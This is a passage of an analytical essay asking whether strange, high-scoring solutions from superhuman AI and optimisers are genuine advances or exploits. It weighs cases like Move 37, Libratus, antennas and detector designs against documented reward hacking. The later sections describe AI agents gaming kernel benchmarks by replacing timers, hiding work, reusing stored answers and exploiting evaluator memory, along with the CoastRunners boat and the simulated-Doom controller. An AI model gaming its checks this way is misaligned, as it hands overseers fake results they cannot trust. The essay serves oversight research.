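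Go professionals have had longer to adapt to superhuman play. A 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues found that human play had improved after superhuman programs appeared. Dharna and colleagues attribute the improvement to players breaking away from traditional strategies. But professionals could also practise with very strong programs in those years, so better play doesn't prove that they understand why the programs' ideas work.

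A solution can be strange because people are unlikely to produce it or because they don't understand why it works, and one kind of strangeness can fade without the other. Once professionals copy a machine's opening, as they have with AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, a model of human play will give it a high probability, but the reasons for it may still be obscure. Kim said in 2023 that people could perhaps explain Move 37 in retrospect, with pages of detail, but didn't know how to generalise it.

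Fading strangeness is also a poor test of whether a solution is genuine, because exploits become less strange with study too. Researchers could explain why the NetHack agent kept eating yellow mold once they understood what the success check accepted. Finding an explanation for a strange solution should therefore not reassure an overseer unless the explanation shows that the solution is genuine.

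### From single moves to whole solutions

Before the lesson, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in only about a quarter of the positions, which also gives a rough idea of how often a superhuman program plays a move that top players wouldn't. If "strange" meant only that a grandmaster would play something else, $P(S \mid G)$ would be about 0.75 in this sample. The likelihood ratio could then be at most $1/0.75$, or about 1.33, so strangeness would be nearly worthless as evidence of an exploit.

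But that figure is too high for chess as a whole. The researchers selected these positions to illustrate concepts missing from human games, and they used only positions where two superhuman versions of AlphaZero disagreed. In ordinary games many moves are nearly forced, such as recapturing a piece, and a grandmaster and a program will usually agree on them. A grandmaster may also choose a different move and still find AlphaZero's natural.

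A high rate of agreement on single moves wouldn't mean that whole solutions look ordinary, however. Suppose that only 5% of a program's moves would strike an expert as strange, and that each move is independent of the others. The chance that a game of 40 moves contains at least one strange move is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

So an overseer could find 95% of the moves unremarkable and still find something strange in 87% of the games. An overseer who suspects any solution containing a strange step will suspect nearly every long superhuman solution. A rule based on the proportion of strange steps would raise suspicion much less often. The same applies to a long computer program or proof, and anyone who gives a value for $P(S \mid G)$ has to say whether it refers to a single step or the whole solution.

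### Whether concepts converge or become alien again

Researchers also disagree about whether more capable systems will think in terms that people recognise. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, has conjectured that a network's concepts become clearer to people as the network approaches human ability, then become alien again as it passes that level. If so, $P(S \mid G)$ should rise as systems improve.

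Two other hypotheses suggest that different systems converge. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world's structure makes certain concepts useful to almost any mind, so very different minds should arrive at the same ones. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data and tasks represent the world in more similar ways as they get better.

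Chess provides a partial test, because AlphaZero trained without human games. McGrath and colleagues recorded the activity in each layer of its network on positions from 100,000 human games. For each human concept, such as whether the player is in check, they fitted a weighted sum of that activity to predict the concept's value, then tested the prediction on 30,000 new positions. They used parts of the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, as concepts and added 116 of their own. They repeated the procedure for networks from different stages of training.

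AlphaZero's network contained many of these concepts, at least in part. The predictions were often poor until about 32,000 training steps out of a million, then improved rapidly. This favours convergence, since nobody had given AlphaZero the concepts.

A few of the results fit Olah's conjecture. As AlphaZero got stronger, its match with Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell. Stockfish's measure of material (the total value of the pieces) also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

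A less exotic explanation for such declines is that Stockfish's formulas are crude. When McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score, they found 12 positions where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network seems to have accounted for the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula had not. Any chess player would prefer the network's assessment. A program can therefore move away from a formula for a human concept while getting closer to what people mean by that concept.

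Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make the strongest recent claim of alienness in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025). They studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and tested how accurately six concepts, including control of the centre and good posts for knights, could be detected in its activity. Accuracy reached 85% in early layers but was typically 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that AI systems develop "increasingly alien intelligence" as they optimise for performance.

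The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. It compares early and late layers of a single network, while Olah's conjecture is about weaker and stronger systems. The last layers have to choose a move, and they may drop information they no longer need about the position. In AlphaZero, most concepts remained about as easy to detect in the later layers. The network in the experiment also plays at grandmaster level, so it can't show what happens far beyond human ability.

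Low accuracy in detecting a concept may reflect a weak detection method as well as an alien concept. Lomasov and colleagues' most flexible method, which reads all of a layer's activity jointly, was usually 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than their simplest. The whole layer's activity contains at least as much information as any part of it, so the flexible method had probably failed to learn from the limited number of examples.

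Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. With the simplest method, detectors fitted on standard chess lost about 4 to 11 percentage points on this variant. The network's representation of these human concepts seems to depend partly on familiar positions, so a match found in one setting may not hold in another.

Even if two superhuman systems represented the world in the same way, people might not understand either of them. Image classifiers are a small existing example, since separately trained networks often respond alike to patterns that people can't see. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the broader claim that people and networks converge on similar abstractions, which would be more reassuring if it were true.

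Shared concepts don't guarantee familiar solutions either. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's new ideas often combined known chess concepts in ways that break the usual human principles. They suggest that people learn which concepts to consider in a given type of position, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. A grandmaster could have named every concept in the queen sacrifice, but wouldn't have thought that a grip on the board was worth that much in that position. So $P(S \mid G)$ could be high even if all three hypotheses were settled in favour of convergence.

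### Beyond board games

Most of this evidence comes from board games, which may overstate how strange good solutions have to be. Experts have searched for improvements in chess and Go for generations, so human play already includes a large share of the natural-looking ones. In a newer field, such as tuning software for a new type of computer chip, people may not have tried the obvious improvements yet. A system could then do much better than people have by finding improvements that any specialist would accept at once.

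Other features of board games, however, limit how strange a solution can look. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, and a grandmaster can see immediately what each one does to the board. A policy that chose among them at random would give every move a surprisal of only about 5 bits. A system that designs molecules or writes long programs chooses from a vastly larger set, so its solutions can be much further from anything people have considered. Schut and colleagues relied on grandmasters' ability to learn from examples instead of putting AlphaZero's ideas into words, but they say that other fields may require new language.

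The evidence about whether strangeness fades is especially hard to apply outside chess. Kim chose chess because winning and losing are clear, ratings show which players and programs are strongest, and researchers can test whether an expert has learned something by setting a new position. In medicine, she notes, even good doctors disagree, so it is hard to know who represents the best of human knowledge. If a medical system recommended a bizarre treatment and doctors gradually came to find it natural, researchers would have no tablebase or reliable rating to check whether the doctors had learned a new principle or merely become used to a mistake.

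## Strange solutions that proved genuine

The best-documented successes come from games and engineering, which offer an independent check that medicine often lacks. A game ends in an undisputed result, and engineers can build a design and measure it.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Move 37 in March 2016, in the second of its five games against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that Go players learn from a very young age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which was conventionally thought to let the opponent secure too much territory along the side.

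A person was placing AlphaGo's stones on the board, and Silver recalls players thinking that this operator had made a mistake. A professional commentating live put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he assumed that someone had entered it wrongly.

If the move was not the operator's slip, it might have been AlphaGo's mistake. That suspicion was reasonable, because AlphaGo chose moves using its own estimates of its chances of winning, which could be wrong, and some of its odd moves in the fourth game were mistakes. At DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the games to his colleagues when he paused, then tried to work out the reason for the move. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, says they spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

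AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. Silver calls the move brilliant and credits it with the win. But the win alone doesn't prove that the move was good, because a strong player can win despite a poor move.

DeepMind put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, which gives a surprisal of

$$-\log_2 \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

About 325 points on the board were empty, so the move would have had a surprisal of only about 8.3 bits for a player choosing among them at random. By DeepMind's estimate, people were about thirty times less likely to play it than a random player, so they had learned to avoid the move rather than merely overlooked it.

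Later programs make the move look much less remarkable. KataGo is an open-source Go program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. Its main developer reports that a recent version of its neural network gives the move a probability of about 25% (2 bits of surprisal) before the program searches ahead. KataGo's evaluation of the position barely changes over that move and the next two or three, so the move was sound but did not decide the game. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good.

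DeepMind's 13-bit estimate describes human play, while the 2-bit figure comes from KataGo, whose network learned mainly from games the program played against itself. Because these reference policies differ, the drop from 13 bits to 2 doesn't measure how far human opinion has shifted. An overseer who measured strangeness against a trusted Go program like KataGo would have found nothing odd about Move 37.

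The reassessment also makes Move 37 a weaker argument against penalising strangeness. If AlphaGo had other moves that were about as good, a penalty strong enough to exclude Move 37 would have made almost no difference to its play on that turn. The harm would come from applying the penalty on every turn. According to KataGo's developer, Go programs often suggest moves that are only very slightly better on average than those a professional would consider. These small gains add up over a game, and he says it is unheard of for a human to beat the programs by judging long-term advantages better.

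Go programs are weaker at long sequences in which the outcome depends on one exact reply, and professionals still occasionally calculate these better. An overseer therefore has more reason to distrust a strange move in such a sequence than one that, like Move 37, rests on a general judgement of the position.

### Betting a hundred times the pot

The poker program Libratus won with a kind of bet that experts associated with bad players. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built it for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players bet on cards their opponents can't see and may stake everything they have at any time. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown explains that people usually size a bet relative to the pot, the money already staked. With $100 in the pot, they might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus sometimes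 bet around $10,000.

Top players had long ignored such overbets. Many weak players went all in for no good reason and lost, so the bet looked like a beginner's mistake. The top players were right that people who made this bet usually played badly, but that didn't mean the bet itself was bad.

A simplified example shows how an overbet can work. Suppose that the pot is $P$ and a player bets $B$, either with a hand that can't lose or as a bluff with a hand that can't win. An opponent who calls risks $B$ to win $P + B$. The opponent breaks even by calling if the proportion of bluffs among these bets is

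$$b = \frac{B}{P + 2B}$$

In poker, a player betting with a mix of unbeatable hands and bluffs can choose the proportion of bluffs so that the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. That proportion is one third for a bet the size of the pot and 49.8% for a bet of a hundred times the pot. The bettor then gains the whole pot on average with every such bet, bluffs included. For every 100 unbeatable hands, the bettor can add 50 bluffs at the smaller size and 99 at the larger, so the total gain rises from 150 pots to 199.

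A player who gets the balance wrong loses this advantage. The opponent can fold if the bets are almost never bluffs, or call if too many of them are. The example also assumes that the bettor's good hands can't lose, which is often untrue. Brown says overbets work only in the right spots and with the right balance of hands.

He recalls experts with the second-best possible hand taking five minutes to decide whether to call. He took their difficulty as a sign that Libratus was playing well, and a well-balanced bet does leave an opponent with no clearly better choice. But a blunder can also puzzle an opponent, so their difficulty proved little by itself.

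Stronger evidence came from a match in January 2017, when Libratus played four leading professionals for 20 days and 120,000 hands. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or about $14.70 a hand. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each set of cards twice, using a different professional the second time and swapping the two sides' hands. An earlier program had lost a similar match in 2015. Brown says people told his team they did not believe anyone could beat top humans by such a margin.

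At the end of each day, the researchers also gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held, including those that players normally never see. The record would have helped them notice if the program had been bluffing too often or too rarely with its large bets, but they still lost.

That result is stronger evidence for Libratus's strategy as a whole than for its overbets, since the program could have won even if the overbets were a mistake. Their later adoption by human players is better evidence for them. Brown says that the experts left the match intending to use overbets more, and that overbets are now much more common in high-stakes poker.

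### Germany as a naval power

In the board game Diplomacy, players control the European powers before the First World War. They usually negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the Gunboat version, which Meta's program Diplodocus learned, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes the program Diplodocus. "Human-regularized" means that training penalised the program for departing from a model of human play, partly so that it could cooperate with human players. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

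Despite the penalty, some of Diplodocus's play looked wrong to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whom Dharna and colleagues quote. Playing as Germany, which normally relies on armies, Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. Zijlstra calls this "extremely unintuitive", because fleets do little to defend Germany and the plan left its border with France weak. If France attacked, the whole plan could fail.

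Most French players didn't attack because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat. The strategy worked partly because of what opponents believed about it. Anticipating opponents is part of the game, so this doesn't make the strategy an exploit. But it could become less effective if French players learned to attack, so success against one group of players doesn't guarantee success against another. In Go, by contrast, a given final position always gets the same score under the rules.

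Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas. When under attack, he now heads for areas that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of prioritizing his home territory. In one game as England, Diplodocus even abandoned its whole homeland, although this left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

He still won't play the full German opening. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. He says experienced players learn to hang back and see who is friendly, because that gives more consistent results.

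So he doubts that the strategy suits him, but not that it works. Suppose that one opening scores 1 point in 40% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.4, while another always scores 0.35. An evaluator that measures the average will rank the first higher, but a player who wants to avoid disasters may sensibly choose the second. An overseer who cares about consistency can therefore reasonably reject a strange solution even when the evaluator measured what its designers intended.

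### An antenna like a bent paperclip

The evaluator in an engineering search is usually a simulator, which may omit something that matters in the real world, but engineers can check a winning design by building it. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) describe an early success at NASA in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*.

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) needed small antennas for three satellites. Each antenna had to work at two frequencies and over a wide range of directions, and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres across. Researchers used a program that built candidates from instructions to extend a wire, bend it or split it into branches. A simulator calculated how well each candidate would transmit and receive, and the program altered and recombined the best ones to make new candidates.

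The resulting antennas looked like bent paperclips, without the regularity that engineers usually give an antenna. No one could tell from the shape why each bend was where it was. The simulator could have been wrong about such shapes, since its users had little experience with them, and that would have discredited the designs.

The researchers tested this by building antennas and measuring them in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the researchers also tested pairs on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas from a contractor achieved 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the requirements changed too, and the team produced a new design and a working prototype in about a month. The satellites flew in March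 2006 with evolved antennas.

An overseer could accept the antenna without understanding it, as with FunSearch's cap sets. But an object that fits in one hand is easy to test, and many designs are far too large to test this way.

### Detectors that nobody has built

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the arms' lengths. A passing wave changes one length relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

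*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better detector layouts using a program called Urania. The search began with a grid of beam splitters and mirrors that could imitate a huge variety of detectors. Urania could add or remove parts by adjusting continuous settings, because a mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror. It improved about a thousand candidates in parallel, using a simulator called Finesse to calculate the sensitivity of each, and deleted parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

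The researchers compared the winners with Voyager, a proposed successor to the present LIGO detectors. For a fair comparison, they first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings separately for each scientific target. Otherwise Urania could have won merely by choosing better settings for a familiar layout. These are the largest improvements in sensitivity that they found:

| Target | Frequencies | Compared with tuned Voyager | Compared with original Voyager |
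|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

For early black holes, most of the apparent gain over the original Voyager came from tuning rather than a new layout. The table also gives peak values. Averaged over its frequency range, the best supernova design improved sensitivity by a factor of 1.6 and the best merger design by 4.1. The volume of space a detector covers, and with it the number of events it can observe, grows roughly as the cube of its sensitivity, so a factor of 4.1 would mean nearly 70 times as many mergers.

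In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025), Adhikari says the AI's first designs looked like "alien things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. He would have called even the simplified versions ridiculous if a student had brought them to him.

He had good reason to be suspicious, because the same search had produced exploits. The simulator calculated sensitivity only at selected frequencies. When the researchers selected too few, Urania found designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. These designs scored well but would have been nearly useless at the frequencies in between. The researchers prevented this by testing 100 frequencies across each range.

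A second problem, addressed only later, was that the score left out thermal noise, the random jiggling of the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers calculated this noise for their simplified designs, they found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Longer cavities allow a wider beam, which averages out more of the jiggling. Krenn and colleagues say that the general-purpose design still needs better coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies.

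The researchers took months to understand how the designs worked. Nearly all the designs they examined feed laser light in from the sides of the arms instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar layout decades earlier. The general-purpose design also passes the outgoing light through an extra three-kilometre cavity, which uses the pressure of light on the mirrors to reduce quantum noise. Adhikari's team traced this idea to theoretical work by Russian physicists that, according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had pursued experimentally.

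These links to known physics make a simulator error less likely, but a complete detector still might not work. According to *Generative Optical Design*, a page from Adhikari's group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, the score still omits some sources of noise, including the mirrors' suspensions and the systems that keep the mirrors aligned, and adding them may change which layouts are best.

All the detector designs remain simulations, so they are promising but it is too early to call them proven. Kuthunur's *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few could become upgrades to existing sites after successful testing. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026) says that physicists are still discussing the design and location of the next generation of detectors. Adhikari estimates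 that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if the ideas had been available during its construction, which would be a valuable gain but far below the factors in the table.

Replacing the slow simulator with a neural network that approximates it could make the score more or less trustworthy. Krenn and colleagues suggested this approach, and *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) develops it. A faster evaluator leaves more time to test extra sources of noise. But it can also be wrong in ways the original simulator isn't, particularly about layouts unlike those it learned from. Running the winners through the original simulator would catch these errors, but not errors that both evaluators share.

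Unlike the detectors, a smaller experiment designed by Krenn's group has been built and shown to work. In the 1990s Zeilinger and his colleagues showed how to entangle two particles that had never interacted. From 2021 Krenn's group used a program called PyTheus to design optical experiments. Its layout for this task looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was convinced it must be wrong. The layout used ideas from a separate area of physics and was simpler than the original. A mathematical analysis confirmed that the design should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing reported that they had built it and that it worked.

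### Why the score could be trusted

Nobody had to trust an unfamiliar evaluator to accept Move 37 or the ST5 antenna as genuine. The rules of Go define winning exactly, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out. The antenna's simulator could have been wrong, but the chamber provided a separate measurement. Libratus and Diplodocus learned largely by playing against themselves and then had to beat human players.

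An exploit was therefore unlikely in these cases before anyone saw the strange solution. If the prior odds of an exploit are 1 to 1,000 and strangeness multiplies them by ten, the odds are still only 1 to 100. With a less reliable evaluator and prior odds of 1 to 2, the same evidence would raise them to 5 to 1. It is consistent to be unconcerned about Move 37 but suspicious of an equally strange solution scored by a weak evaluator.

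Accounts like these favour successes as well as surprises. Lanctot remembers people printing T-shirts of Move 37, yet KataGo's developer says that other surprises from Go programs have since had a much bigger effect on professional play. The detector project published more than 50 of its successful designs in a public collection, but its paper mentions the designs that exploited the tested frequencies only in a bracketed remark and a sentence in the appendix, and gives no count of them.

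This kind of selection can badly distort the record. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 strange, high-scoring solutions are genuine, and that people retell the stories of all 10 but of only 1 in 100 failures. About half the stories would then be about genuine solutions, even though 99% of the solutions had failed.

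## Strange behaviour that proved to be gaming, error or damage

A strange solution that is not a genuine advance is sometimes a mistake rather than an exploit. In other cases the system completes the task in a way that strains the equipment or works only in one laboratory, because the score did not account for either problem. An overseer who checks only for cheating will miss both the mistakes and these flawed successes.

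### Points without a race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect success in the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

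The boat's behaviour was strange because it took a route outside the task, and anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. This was much harder to tell from the score. A good racing agent might well beat people by 20%, so someone who read only the results could have attributed the gain to better steering.

Dharna and colleagues point out that this behaviour required a lagoon and targets that came back, as well as the scoring rule. With a slightly different layout, the same rule might have produced a boat that raced, so a designer who tested the rule on another course could have found nothing wrong with it.

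OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to complete the course. This amounts to using a reference policy and would probably have worked here. OpenAI also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that this could go wrong too. An agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving it as a minor matter in a game where it is serious.

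### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady, repeating signal. Engineers normally set the signal's frequency with a capacitor and a resistor. Layzell wanted a precise frequency without capacitors, so he gave the evolutionary search ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A computer wired up each candidate circuit, measured its output and bred new candidates from the best.

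The score for any signal above 60 cycles a second was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and $k$ is a constant. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. The second term is largest when the signal is exactly on target and doesn't vary. The first term rewards any output at all, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors almost never start oscillating by chance, so the search needed something easier to begin with.

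Some of the high-scoring circuits turned out not to be oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. The 20 readings took 2 milliseconds in total, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

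Dharna and colleagues retell this story without mentioning that half of the 20 runs succeeded. The successful runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, and these circuits were also very strange. Bird and Layzell struggled to explain how the circuits worked. Simulated versions failed to oscillate, even though the simulations included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the hardware.

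An overseer who rejected every circuit that nobody could explain would have rejected the real oscillators along with the radios. The oscilloscope could distinguish the two because it showed what the score was supposed to measure, over a longer period than the evaluator had used.

### Fireballs that vanished

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used two neural networks to imitate the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed the game's images, and the other learned to predict what would happen next. The researchers then trained a small controller to play entirely within this imitation.

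In some runs, according to Dharna and colleagues, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements extinguished it. The trick does not work in Doom itself. The controller could find it because it received the simulator's internal state, whereas a player sees only the screen. It had learned to steer towards situations unlike the training data, where the simulator's predictions were wrong.

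A vanishing fireball would look impossible to anyone who knew the game, so this was also a route outside the task. The decisive test was to run the controller in Doom itself, which Ha and Schmidhuber did in *World Models* (2018). The score was the number of time steps the player survived. With very little randomness in the simulator's predictions, a controller scored about 2,090 in the simulator but 190 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. When they added randomness, which made the simulator harder to manipulate, another controller scored only about 920 in the simulator but about 1,090 in the real game.

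### Kernels that were too fast

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU). Most AI systems run on GPUs, so faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. Sakana claimed that some of its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard software library.

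Outsiders who tested Sakana AI's CUDA kernels could not confirm the claimed speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company later admitted its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, called some of the kernels bogus but some of the results impressive.

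*KernelBench v0.1*, from Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind the benchmark that Sakana used, describes how such an exploit can work. The evaluator reads a kernel's output from a reused region of memory. If the correct answer is still there from an earlier calculation, a kernel that does nothing will pass and will also be very fast.

These kernels were strange because they scored far above expectation. An overseer can use the hardware's limits to check whether such a score is possible. Suppose that an operation has to read 4 gigabytes from memory that supplies 2 terabytes a second. It must take at least 2 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds means that the kernel skipped some of the reading or that the timer was wrong. Krenn's limit of nine dimensions, which seemed just as firm, depended on a mistaken assumption about how crystals emit photons. The limit on a kernel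 depends on an assumption too, that the operation needs all the data. If the mathematics allows a shortcut, a kernel can beat the limit legitimately.

Researchers continued to use Sakana's results after the flaw was discovered. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it gamed the evaluation or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved to the next fastest. This order makes sense because exploits that fake a large speedup rank at the top. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found kernels that passed the original benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

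The problem continued in 2026 with newer systems. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. These were the most common exploits:

| Exploit | How it worked | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result back | 259 (6.4%) |
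| Altered timer | Replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times | 134 (3.3%) |
| Hidden work | Ran calculations where the timer did not record them | 100 (2.5%) |
| Stored answers | Saved results during the correctness check and reused them during timing | 67 (1.6%) |

Replacing the timer clearly falls outside the task. Lower precision is harder to classify from the code, because engineers routinely use it to speed up AI. It was an exploit here because the task called for more precise numbers and the check on the result did not detect the difference.

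Some exploits also make a kernel look more original than it is. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports code that computed the answer with a standard routine, then passed it through a custom kernel that only copied it. Other code added zeros to the data and multiplied it by one. The researchers looked for such tricks by using a language-model judge and by tracing which parts of a program could run.

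*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) investigated how many exploits remain after better checks. It corrected the earlier benchmark by adding hidden tests and by letting PyTorch use TF32, a faster and less precise number format, which made the comparison with new kernels fairer. Across five models, 453 kernels still passed the tests and ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then separately examined the code of each kernel. The audit confirmed only six exploits (1.3%), though this figure would not include any that both models missed.

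### AlphaGo after move 78

AlphaGo played Move 37, the best-known genuine surprise, and three days later it played some of the best-known bad moves. Lee Sedol had already lost the match when the fourth game began on 13 March 2016. On move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gave for Move 37.

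Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The program then estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate did not fall sharply until about move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that professionals considered plainly bad, and it later resigned.

A common explanation for the bad moves is that AlphaGo maximised its estimated chance of winning, whatever the margin. When every sound move seems to lose, a crude threat that would win if the opponent ignored it can look like the best chance. A professional will answer the threat, often leaving the program in a worse position. The strangest moves therefore resulted largely from the earlier mistake.

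Whether move 79 was an exploit depends on which evaluator is meant. The game was scored correctly under the rules of Go, and AlphaGo lost. But AlphaGo chose its moves using its own estimate of its chance of winning, which was far too high. In that narrow sense the move exploited AlphaGo's own evaluator, though AlphaGo gained nothing from it.

Like Move 37, AlphaGo's moves after Lee's wedge were strange because a professional would have been very unlikely to play them. Observers had good reason to trust the program's record both times, and more reason by the fourth game, when it had won all three previous games. The first sign of trouble was the program's falling estimate of its chance of winning, which only DeepMind's staff could see. Everyone else had to rely on the position as it developed.

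Later analysis suggests that Lee's own move should have failed against the right reply. The move was very strange, and it succeeded because of a weakness in AlphaGo, but exploiting an opponent's weakness is a legitimate way to win in Go.

### Deep Blue's forty-fourth move

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, then world champion. On its 44th move in the first game, in a losing position, it moved a rook with no visible purpose. It resigned one move later.

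Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) gives an explanation of Deep Blue's rook move from Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers. A bug had left Deep Blue unable to choose a move, so it fell back on a safeguard that picked one at random. The move was simply an error, and unlike AlphaGo's move 79, it had not scored well by the program's own estimate.

The book also says that Kasparov's side took the move as a sign of deep calculation, deciding that Deep Blue had rejected a more natural move because it could see a forced checkmate more than 20 moves ahead. The story comes mainly from Frederic Friedel, who advised Kasparov on computer chess.

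The evidence for the bug is fairly good, since Campbell helped build the machine, though he was speaking many years later. The evidence for Kasparov's reaction is weaker. Friedel was close to him during the match, so his account is good evidence that the team discussed such an explanation, but it is still one person's report of what another believed. Kasparov's public complaints at the time concerned the second game, in which he resigned a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn. Kasparov has denied the popular story that the random move unnerved him and so cost him that game, and the story is conjecture.

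If Friedel's account is right, the experts found a coherent reason for a move that had none, and their explanation credited the machine with more skill than the move showed. An overseer who knows that a system is stronger than any human runs a serious risk of making the same mistake, because almost any move then seems to deserve a clever explanation. Exposing the error took somebody who knew how the program worked, since nobody could have found it by studying the chess position.

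### A stable plasma and the wrong coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine used in nuclear fusion research to confine a plasma, an extremely hot gas, with magnetic fields. To keep the plasma stable, a controller must constantly adjust the currents in many magnetic coils. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had refined their controllers over years and, according to Dharna and colleagues, doubted that a neural network could match them. A team including Martin Riedmiller trained one by reinforcement learning, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

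The physicists were amazed, and then they noticed that the controller was using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller says a human designer would never have used them that way. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the team not to use it again in case something broke.

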